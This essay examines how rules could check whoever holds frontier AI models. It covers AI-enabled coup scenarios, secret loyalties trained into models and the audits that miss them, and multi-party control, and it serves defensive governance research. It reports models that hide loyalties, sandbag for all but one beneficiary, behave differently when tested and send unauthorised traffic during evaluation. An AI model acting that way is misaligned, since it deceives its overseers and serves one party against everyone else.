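# Governing who controls frontier AI models, to prevent concentration of power

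## What governing the holder of a model means, and why it matters

Governing control over frontier AI means using rules and institutions to bind whoever holds frontier models, whether company leaders, owners, public agencies or heads of government. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most AI safety rules deal with the model itself. Their main tool is the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, usually in a dangerous field such as cyberattack or biology. Rules about holders address a different worry, that a model may do exactly what its holder asks and so help the holder dominate everyone else. This outcome is usually called power concentration, in which a small group gains control over others and existing institutions can no longer check or reverse it.

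### The case of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but kept it off general sale. Anthropic explained in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, that it made this decision because of a large increase in capabilities. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in critical infrastructure. One company therefore decided who could use a very strong hacking tool, and for what. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, it allowed eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software to use the model for defensive security work.

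Others soon wanted a say in who could use the model. Some government agencies asked to join, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported talks about the terms, even though Anthropic was then feuding with the Pentagon. When Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 companies, the White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relays a Bloomberg story sourced to an anonymous official. The two sides seem to have reached some agreement afterwards. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced that the company was extending access to about 150 new organisations after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government.

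By 12 June, Anthropic had launched a successor model in what it describes as two configurations. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. That day the government issued an export-control directive, which forbids transferring a technology to foreign persons without a licence. It covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, as Fortune (2026) noted. To comply, Anthropic disabled both versions for all customers. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with official approval, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records.

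### Kinds of control

Nobody in this story had complete control of the model. A holder is any person or body that can train, copy, run, alter or command a model. Different people can have those powers at the same time.

| Kind of control | What it allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Choosing the data, the behaviour to reward and the safeguards | The developer's research staff, under its executives |
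| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Copying, running and altering the model | The developer, and anyone who obtains a copy |
| Computing power | Running many copies, or training a successor | Cloud companies, and developers with their own data centres |
| Internal use | Deciding which staff may use a model, with which safeguards and for what | The developer's executives |
| Contracts | Setting customers' terms and withdrawing the service | The developer, and customers large enough to bargain |
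| Legal command | Ordering another holder to stop, restrict access or supply information | Governments, as far as the law allows |

A customer can use a model without having its weights. Glasswing partners sent their requests through Anthropic's service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which is why Anthropic could later switch off the successor model for everybody in an evening. Computing power matters separately, since weights are of little use without the machines to run them. It also came up in the dispute over the 70 companies. White House AI adviser David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. A company spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)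 that "Compute is not a constraint".

Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones, is probably the kind of control that outsiders find hardest to reach. Mills (2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported in *Scoop* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People in and around the two companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Reserving models this way would lower the risk of misuse by customers, but it would also leave the strongest systems with fewer people.

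The line between legal command and informal pressure is not always clear. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, December 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause work on mathematics that might help to break encryption, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and signals intelligence agency, was worried that China might steal the results. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that unreleased models had helped the two companies find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods unpublished. A few people in companies and agencies therefore decided what everyone else would learn, and when. There are good reasons to keep a flaw in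 encryption secret, which is partly why such control is hard for outsiders to judge.

Control is checked when someone independent of the holder can learn of a misuse, challenge it, stop it and impose consequences. The June directive shows why the ability to stop a holder is not enough. The US government could stop Anthropic, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the company had only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. The statement adds that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, and the public has only its account of the evidence. Still, the government was then acting as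 a holder itself, and its control needed checking too. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei likens this to a secret regulatory regime but mostly approves of it.

### Why rulers have needed other people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the worst that an unchecked holder of a model could do. They begin by observing that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can work slowly, leak information, strike or refuse orders.

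Davidson explains how military coups work in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025. Officers seize key buildings and declare that they are in charge. Following Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson says that success depends on what soldiers expect each other to do. They do not want to fight one another, so each tries to end up on the side that the rest will join. Plotters capture the radio station, announce that the army supports them and wait. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it starts to come true. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the other soldiers dislike the plotters, because those soldiers do not know that the others share their dislike.

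In an executive coup, which is slower, a head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check remains. Davidson's example is Venezuela. This leader also needs a broad coalition and has to offer it a justification it can accept. Leaders still depend on others after they take power. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back.

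Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of all these people. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. This estimate assumes the systems use computing power as efficiently as a human brain, so it is better read as a rough guide to scale than as a forecast. For physical work, Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that large-scale production could bring this below $1.

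### The three risk factors

An AI workforce could be trained to be loyal to a single leader, following that leader's instructions even when they conflict with laws, norms or other people's orders. In one path to this outcome, competition pushes companies and armies to automate. Someone then has to specify how the new systems should rank the law against a superior's orders, and the superior, who has legitimate authority, presses for obedience. Even without that pressure, the rules are hard to write. It is unclear, for instance, what a system should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about what is legal. A war or other emergency then cuts review short, and an ambiguous rule is adopted. As a result, machines that carry out illegal orders replace soldiers who might have refused them.

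Forethought does not think this will happen by default. It expects military and government systems to get a lot of scrutiny, but fears that determined leaders will get past it. Davidson told AXRP that current US law might allow the military to program its robots to simply follow the commander-in-chief.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve one person or group against its stated rules. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the person most likely to create one. In its scenario, this person would first replace engineers with openly obedient AI systems, then tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation without any human seeing the work. Each generation would pass the disposition on to its successor. Eventually the company's systems would design military ones, which an army would buy and deploy without knowing what they contained.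 In April 2025 Forethought considered it very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because doing so took a lot of technical work and the known forms of deception were easy to discover. It expects automated AI research to make this much easier, though it allows that detection will improve as well. Davidson suggests that secret loyalties in 10 per cent of the machines could be enough if the other 90 per cent default to inaction in a crisis.

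Exclusive access to the strongest capabilities is dangerous even if no government or army has deployed AI widely. If everyone had similar systems, rival groups could keep each other in check. Forethought expects the number of frontier developers to fall as training costs rise, as AI speeds up the leading developer's own research, and perhaps as a government merges several projects into one. It also expects access to narrow inside each developer, as the company restricts its most dangerous capabilities to a few employees, the chief executive demands an exemption, and automation replaces the researchers who would otherwise need access. Those who still have access could use the systems to design weapons in secret, hack an automated army, or plan an ordinary political takeover with far better advice than any opponent has.

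Evidence from late 2026 supports part of this account. The gap that Mills reports between internal and public models fits the account's prediction, and it seems large. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. But access to Mythos has widened since April. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, and that vetted security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos 5.2. No single company is far ahead of all the others in public models, either. In Anthropic's own comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 per cent on a test of business workflows, while Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 per cent. However, such comparisons leave out unreleased models, which matter most for exclusive access.

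The risk factors also make one another worse. Openly obedient systems inside a company are well suited to inserting secret loyalties into models, and a large technical lead helps to hide those loyalties. A secretly loyal model could then deliberately underperform for everyone except whoever it serves, including the people who test it. Whoever it serves would have exclusive access to its full capabilities, even though others seemed to have the same access.

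### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published it. These systems would surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. Mills reports that by November 2026 internal models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, although their recent advances had shocked researchers. AI with open or secret loyalties could enable a coup only if governments and armies also deployed it in important roles. No AI-enabled coup has happened, so the case rests on mechanisms and invented scenarios. More than 200 ordinary coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but rarely in mature democracies. A sceptic can accept every mechanism and still doubt that leaders would get past scrutiny, or that any group would stay far enough ahead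 of its rivals for long enough to seize power.

Executives or officials could abuse their position even if several comparable companies exist, though a single dominant project would raise the risk. The target could be a democracy or an autocracy.

The argument also does not depend on whether developers solve alignment, meaning whether they can make a system pursue the goals they intend. If they can, they could align it to one person. If they fail without noticing, someone might stage a coup with systems that only appear obedient, and it could succeed until the systems took power themselves. Visible misalignment is the exception, because few plotters would rely on a tool that obviously does not work. Grey and Segerie (2025) draw a similar distinction in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, where misuse can involve a system that functions exactly as designed, and power concentration is a systemic risk that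 does not require any AI system to behave badly. A coup would fit both categories, and they accept that most real risks will span more than one.

### Four levers

Four kinds of rule could place checks on whoever holds a model. Board and ownership rules work from inside a company and can restrain or remove the executives who direct training and internal use. Transparency about internal use would let outsiders learn of misuse in time to challenge it. Multi-party control requires several independent parties to consent to certain actions, such as copying a model's weights or removing its safeguards. Limits on government apply to the state's power to command a model's holder by law, and to the models the state buys, runs or builds.

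The levers can work against each other. A government strong enough to overrule a company's executives has more power to abuse. Letting the company refuse the government can guard against that abuse, but it also gives the company more power.

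## What a passed model test does and does not show about control

All four of these levers act on people and institutions, but the safety rules that developers publish act mostly on models, for good reasons. A developer can give every model the same test, an outsider can repeat it, and no company can complain that a regulator singled it out. Nobody has to judge whether a particular chief executive is trustworthy, which would be difficult and even harder to defend in court. Tests also show when a model becomes capable enough for its misuse to matter. A model that cannot help with a cyberattack gives its holder little to abuse, so a rule that starts at a measured level of capability can exempt weak models and their small developers. When a government directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, an agreed test of the safeguards would at least have given both sides the same evidence to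 discuss.

### How a score becomes a decision

Developers explain what they will do with test results in safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company defined levels of capability and matched each to a set of safeguards. It promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares 12 company policies. Most of them describe dangerous capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. GovAI adds that these frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, so their omissions matter outside the companies too.

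OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps in more detail. Staff test models against a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each category of risk. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model reaches High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards to use, OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. In a document on how its practices fit California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework remains the foundation of its approach.

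Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works similarly. If a model reaches none of the levels Google has defined, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment. If the model reaches one, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, and whether other public models are already as capable. Google concedes that these assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

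So senior people in the company judge what to do about a score. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) found from public sources that chief executives, chief scientists, scaling officers and safety committees still make the most consequential go/no-go decisions. This arrangement is reasonable if the worry is a dangerous model, but it also means that a chief executive helps to decide whether the risk of their own misuse of the model is acceptable.

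### The risk missing from the frameworks

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not list power concentration among the risks they test for. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, and it has a second list of five capabilities that need more research. To join the main list, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Power concentration could meet most of these conditions if Forethought is right about coups. The difficulty is measuring it, because OpenAI would need a capability evaluation that closely tracks the harm. A quick, bloodless takeover might also not count as severe, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

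Google tests its models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattack, and for harmful manipulation. Its framework also has levels for automated AI research and misalignment, partly because Google fears that such research could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks. That concern is fairly close to power concentration, but the framework measures what a model can do and has no level for who commands it.

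Both companies also aim their misuse safeguards at external users. Google requires deployment safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. For a model at OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse for external deployment and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. These requirements therefore protect staff who use the model internally from a misaligned model more than they protect everyone else from staff who misuse it. OpenAI's security controls may catch some of those staff.

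Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, comes closest to a rule about the people who control a model. It has a threshold for models that can automate research in fields where fast progress could disrupt "the global balance of power". Anthropic recommends that a developer of such models make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use them to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to need controls on employees "up to and including the company’s CEO". But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says that it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. For its own part, it plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including concerning behaviour by insiders.

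Anthropic makes an exception if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It then commits to delaying development and deployment until it has a strong argument, along the lines of the industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. According to Forethought, a large lead of this kind is what makes exclusive access dangerous. However, Anthropic itself judges whether it is that far ahead. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, also normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

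### The same weights in different hands

Adding a power-concentration test to these frameworks would not be enough, because a capability evaluation measures only the model. Legitimacy depends on who holds the model, what authority they act under, and who can check them. Two holders of the same model can differ completely in what authority they have and who can check them.

Suppose one company keeps a model's weights on servers that log every use, and an outside body can read the logs and veto dangerous uses. At another company, one executive has an unrestricted private copy of the same weights, with no logs. An examiner who tests both copies will get the same scores, apart from random variation, because the weights are identical.

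Now suppose the examiner does not know which arrangement a company has, but thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that control is checked. Suppose also that the model passes the test 90 per cent of the time, whoever holds it. Bayes' rule, which tells the examiner how far to revise a belief in the light of new evidence, gives:

P(checked | pass) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8

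The examiner's estimate is still 80 per cent. The 0.9 cancels, as would any other pass rate, so a harder test or a longer series of tests would not change the estimate. Logs and a record of a veto in use would help, because they are evidence about the arrangement itself. If 90 per cent of companies with checked control could produce convincing records when an inspector asked, and only 10 per cent of the others could fake them, seeing the records would raise the probability that control is checked from 80 to about 97 per cent.

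Real companies do not hold identical weights, and a company that accepts outside checks may also train its models more carefully. If so, a good safety score seems to be weak evidence of good checks, but only because the two habits are correlated. A leader who wanted to escape scrutiny could train the model very carefully and still keep a private copy.

The test result is still useful, because it shows how much is at risk in the 20 per cent of cases where control is unchecked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gap between what AI systems can do and the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to constrain them. A capability evaluation measures only the first. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that neither has an agreed scale, so the size of the gap can't be calculated. But a high score is at least a good reason to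 examine the institutions.

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) makes a related distinction between a provider's safety work and its authority to decide. A provider may know better than anyone how dangerous its model is, yet have no good claim to the final say over what a hospital or a bank does with it. The paper argues for a control method that Wang designed, but the distinction does not depend on that method.

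### Models that could refuse their holder

A defender of testing can fairly object that the example above treats a model as a neutral tool. A model could refuse orders, just as the soldiers and civil servants rulers have needed could. If the executive with the private copy asked for help with a coup and the model declined, the copy would be much less dangerous. An examiner can test whether a model refuses such requests.

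Developers describe how they want a model to behave in documents called model specs or constitutions. Forethought recommends that these documents forbid AI systems from assisting with coups and require them to follow the law. It says systems that do AI research should also refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a secret loyalty. It also wants several independent groups to attack the models to test whether they still follow the rules.

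A rule to follow the law would not be enough alone, because the protection it gives depends on what the law forbids. Forethought imagines an AI project where some engineers want their automated replacements to have ethical limits as well as legal ones, but management successfully argues that ethical limits would harm productivity. The replacements would then insert a secret loyalty if asked, as long as this was legal.

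Refusal is a real but limited exception to the argument from identical weights. It reduces the harm that an unchecked holder can do with one version of a model, but it gives outsiders no way to learn of the request or punish whoever made it. A holder who can train the model can also try to train it not to refuse. Anthropic acknowledges that a developer has to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than its products, and for unauthorised changes to its models. It already offered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with different safeguards, so a test of how often Fable 5 refused would not have shown what a user could get Mythos 5 to do.

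### Searching for a hidden loyalty

A secret loyalty bears on control even more directly, because it determines whom the model serves. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to handle open loyalties, but that hidden ones need technical solutions. It also gives some grounds for optimism. Because a secret loyalty benefits a particular person or state, auditors can check whether a model treats that beneficiary differently from comparable people or states.

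No one has shown that a developer deliberately put a secret loyalty into a deployed frontier model. The nearest case is ambiguous. In July 2025, users saw Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from.

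Researchers have therefore built test cases. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, red teams trained models to have hidden objectives, and blue teams with varying kinds of access tried to detect them (Lamerton and Roger, 2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*). Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, could recover the hidden objectives. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model did not work at all under realistic conditions, although *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls the results of questioning mixed.

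Lamerton and Roger then tested secret loyalties specifically. They gave three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a model with openly available weights, a narrow loyalty to one politician. The models behaved normally with most users, but if a user had extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on those views, even through violence. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the new conversations that should have triggered it, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

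Lamerton and Roger audited the models with five standard techniques that examine only what a model writes, such as questioning it directly or supplying the first words of its answer. These found nothing when the auditor knew only that secret loyalties were possible, or knew which circumstances activated the loyalty but not whom it served. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the techniques succeeded between 0 and 17 per cent of the time. An automated auditing agent called Petri also failed to distinguish the loyal models reliably from unmodified ones unless it was given both the politician's name and the activating circumstances.

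Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how concerning samples of the training conversations were. When one in eight conversations came from the loyalty training, five of the seven that got the highest rating came from it too. When the share was about 3 per cent, one of the three that got the highest rating did. These numbers are small, but a single suspicious conversation may be enough to start an investigation.

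It is hard to know how far these results extend to frontier models. The Qwen models are much smaller, each technique got only 30 attempts per model and level of knowledge, and Lamerton and Roger did not try methods that look inside a model, which may work better. But they think a well-resourced attacker could make a loyalty that activates more reliably, and other research suggests that attackers can disguise the training data. Pistillo and colleagues report that, among larger models, standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models their trainers had intentionally misaligned. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently during them.

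### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that audits improve a great deal. Before an audit, an examiner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a secret loyalty. The audit detects 75 per cent of secret loyalties and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of models without one. These figures are purely illustrative. If the audit finds nothing, the probability becomes:

P(loyalty | clean) = (0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.025 / 0.88 ≈ 0.03

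The fall from 10 to about 3 per cent is a real gain. The argument from identical weights does not apply to this test, because the two possibilities involve different weights and the result can distinguish them. But the gain depends heavily on the detection rate. If the audit caught only 10 per cent of loyalties, which is within the range Lamerton and Roger found when the auditor knew the politician's name, a clean result would leave the probability at about 9.5 per cent. Repeating the audit might not help much, because the same methods would probably miss the same loyalty again.

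The quality of an audit also depends on the company that holds the model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* proposes contests between teams that plant hidden behaviour and teams that look for it, and the searchers are better equipped if the company's information security is good. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, treat model audits as one of four defences, alongside secure infrastructure with logs that nobody can alter, checks on training data, and monitoring of the model in use. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped. An outside auditor would need the company's help with most of this, and the company's leaders may be the people under suspicion. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends that strict controls on access to the training process apply to executives as well.

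An audit that finds no secret loyalties also does not rule out open ones. A company could train a model to obey its chief executive in everything, write this down in the model spec, and pass the audit because the loyalty would not be secret.

The 3 per cent figure applies only to the version that the auditors examined. Lamerton and Roger added their loyalty to finished models and barely changed how those models responded to ordinary requests, so a holder could retrain a model after the audit without its users noticing. If there is a one in five chance that the version in use is not the audited one, and an unaudited version still has a 10 per cent chance of being loyal, the overall probability rises from about 3 to more than 4 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because someone who secretly replaces an audited model is likely to have a reason, such as adding a loyalty.

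The holder may also never submit a particular version for testing. Google's framework calls for a full capability assessment before a new frontier model is first deployed externally, so a model kept for internal use would not trigger it. Anthropic's risk reports cover some unreleased models, but Anthropic decides which are risky enough to include. A chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model could have the public version audited and keep the loyal one inside the company.

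## The case for dividing control so that no one can act alone

Because company leaders can keep a model away from auditors, one response is to prevent any chief executive, president or general from acting alone with a model. People who hold this view object to sole control by anyone, and do not claim that companies are worse than governments or the reverse.

*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, states, "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence." This includes the government, a safety-conscious company and even a well-aligned AI. The essay argues that the United States did well for 250 years because of its checks and balances, though not all its presidents were saints or geniuses. Real dangers have also been used to justify taking away freedoms. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and the NSA did face terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there,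 but the essay argues that in hindsight these dangers did not justify the loss of freedom. It acknowledges that AI will keep growing larger and more expensive, which favours a few rich parties, but maintains that people can still choose how to distribute the power.

The essay does not explain how to divide a system housed in a few enormous data centres. ForkLog reports a more specific proposal from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who wants "forced diffusion" of control over technologies through common standards, an end to non-compete agreements, and products that work on top of dominant platforms despite the owners' restrictions. These measures would spread knowledge and customers among more companies but would not stop a company's leader from misusing an internal model.

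### Forethought's recommendations

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes a more detailed plan, in which developers and governments write rules for legitimate use, enforce them technically, and give more people the power to intervene. The paper discusses who could remove these measures only in general terms, so the last column of the table below extends its reasoning to each one.

| Measure | Risk factor it targets | Who could remove it |
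|---|---|---|
| **For developers** | | |
| Rules against helping with coups, in model specs and government contracts | Open and secret loyalties | Company leaders can rewrite a spec, but changing a contract takes both parties |
| Tests by several independent groups of whether models follow the rules | Mainly open loyalties | Company leaders, unless a law or contract requires the tests |
| Audits of models, training data and code | Secret loyalties | Company leaders, with the same exception |
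| Security that also binds senior executives | Secret loyalties, exclusive access | Executives, if security staff go along |
| Disclosure of capabilities, model specs and use of computing power | All three | Company leaders, though outsiders would notice |
| Sharing capabilities with several independent parties | Exclusive access | Company leaders, though those who lose access could resist |
| **For governments** | | |
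| Requiring all of the above by procurement, regulation or statute | All three | The executive for procurement terms, the legislature for statutes |
| Technical oversight staff in the executive and the legislature | Secret loyalties, exclusive access | Whoever controls their budgets and appointments |
| Limits on the state's own AI, including several military suppliers and no single commander of a coup-sized force | Open and secret loyalties | The head of state, unless the limits are in statute |
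| Avoiding a single central project, or building checks into it | Secret loyalties, exclusive access | Whoever sets up the project |

How widely to share access depends on the capability. Forethought would keep military research capabilities away from the public but have several government bodies oversee them. It would give employees and auditors access to AI research capabilities, so that nobody can build a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to detect. It would share strategic advice most widely, ideally with everyone, and otherwise at least with auditors, board members, all political parties and foreign governments.

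Model refusals are not enough, because some steps towards a coup look like ordinary lobbying or security work. Forethought therefore recommends logging requests and later reviewing them alongside the user's role, since a pattern may show up only over many sessions.

Company leaders could remove most of the developers' measures. The more durable ones are those whose removal would take something away from somebody else, such as a contract right or access to a capability.

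### Would leaders agree in advance?

Forethought hopes that powerful people will agree to limits on themselves. It appeals to the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment made famous by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will have. Under those conditions, even a powerful leader should want protection, because someone else might end up with the loyal army.

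Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader values living under a rival's rule at 0, sharing power under checks at 80 and ruling alone at 100. If the leader's chance of winning an unrestricted contest is p, the contest is worth 100p, so the leader should accept limits whenever p is below 0.8. If there are five equally placed contenders, each has a p of 0.2 and the contest is worth 20 to each, so all five should accept limits. A leader who is 90 per cent sure of winning should refuse, because the contest is then worth 90.

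The argument fails once one party is confident enough of winning. But a party with the best model could still lose, since a government could seize the company or allies could defect, and a failed coup could end in prison. Leaders who see little extra value in ruling alone would also need more confidence before trying. Forethought thinks many people who might seize power are opportunists who would take an easy chance but would not put much effort into creating one.

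Heads of state are a harder case, because a sitting president already commands the army and never had to choose the rules without knowing who would hold power. A president who expects to hand over to the other party has some reason to limit the powers of the office, but very little if they plan to stay.

Fear of a coup may also lead leaders to seek more control over AI instead of dividing it. In an online discussion of Forethought's report, a commenter suggested that leaders who believe in the risk might install allies at AI companies so that their own side would carry out any coup. Another participant replied that only one small group can win this way and alliances break easily, so it is better to cooperate with everyone else. That is good advice for most people, but not obviously for the front-runner, so it may be best to agree on limits before anyone takes the lead.

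### Who can say no?

An agreement is worth little if nobody has the authority to enforce it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control, much like checked control, as the ability to notice a serious problem, contest it and stop it. Under this definition, particular people or bodies must hold this ability, be able to use it before it is too late, and answer for failing to do so. An evaluator who can only publish a warning has no control in this sense. Having a power is also not enough if it goes unused. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

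Rosenbacke and colleagues want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people on the inside have the power to stop a system, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that choice, and what powers do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do once AI systems develop their successors too quickly for people to review them?

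A checkable answer has to name a person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement takes effect, and a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It also has to describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that this has not happened. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer a plain admission that nobody has stopped anything yet over an account of the organisation's procedures.

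In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents under evaluation, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. To address the question of speed, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. One company could do this alone. Binding stops would come later, first by contract and then by law. The contract's stops on training and release would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind.

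The paper also collects fifty older mechanisms, from the Roman tribunes' veto to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, and sorts them by the questions they bear on. Fourteen concern saying no inside an organisation, thirteen concern outside checks and ten concern time. Eight bear on the whole argument, and five bear on why the answers should be public. The paper reports that almost every mechanism began as one rule at one point, which one party adopted without waiting for the others.

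The coding does not really support that finding, because it records which question a mechanism illustrates, not how the mechanism began. Some entries also needed agreement from the start, including the 1987 treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the examples illustrative and say they are not evidence that the arrangements would transfer to AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The list is still useful as a collection of designs, partly because it includes failures. One is the Boeing 737 MAX, where the regulator let the manufacturer check much of its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people.

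### Balancing the state, companies and the public

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) focuses less on named individuals than on the balance between whole parts of society. It counts people, the state and enterprises as actors, and adds some AI systems as a fourth because others must now organise their behaviour around what these systems do. It leaves aside whether such systems are conscious.

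The paper lists how each actor can restrain the others. Citizens can vote, protest and strike. The state can regulate companies, tax them and enforce competition law. Companies can lobby the state and own infrastructure that it depends on. But the list also includes regulatory capture as a company's check on the state and surveillance as the state's check on people, so it describes leverage that may or may not be legitimate. Two actors could balance each other while both abused everyone else, so such a balance still needs something like the accountability that Rosenbacke and colleagues demand.

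Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a remedy that draws on James Madison, who helped design the division of powers in the US constitution. Central bodies would have subpoena power and could bar AI from some decisions, such as asylum claims. Local communities could veto AI deployments, and open-source, public and private developers would compete. The researchers warn of "governance theater", where committees multiply and decisions stall, and say the central bodies must be lean and have real authority.

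It would also allow temporary centralisation when capabilities advance quickly and create systemic risks. Forethought would probably be uneasy about this, because rapid progress is also when one group could most easily gain exclusive access. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recommend expiry dates for emergency uses of AI, but these work only if whoever holds the emergency power lets it expire.

### What dividing control costs

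Checks take time, during which a rival without them will keep advancing. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 follow-up, concedes that some rules may slow adoption and that protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition. It prefers safeguards that reduce capability very little. Such safeguards are also harder to remove, because a leader cannot so easily blame them for losing the race. For example, logging requests delays almost nobody, while requiring two institutions to approve every training run could cause serious delays.

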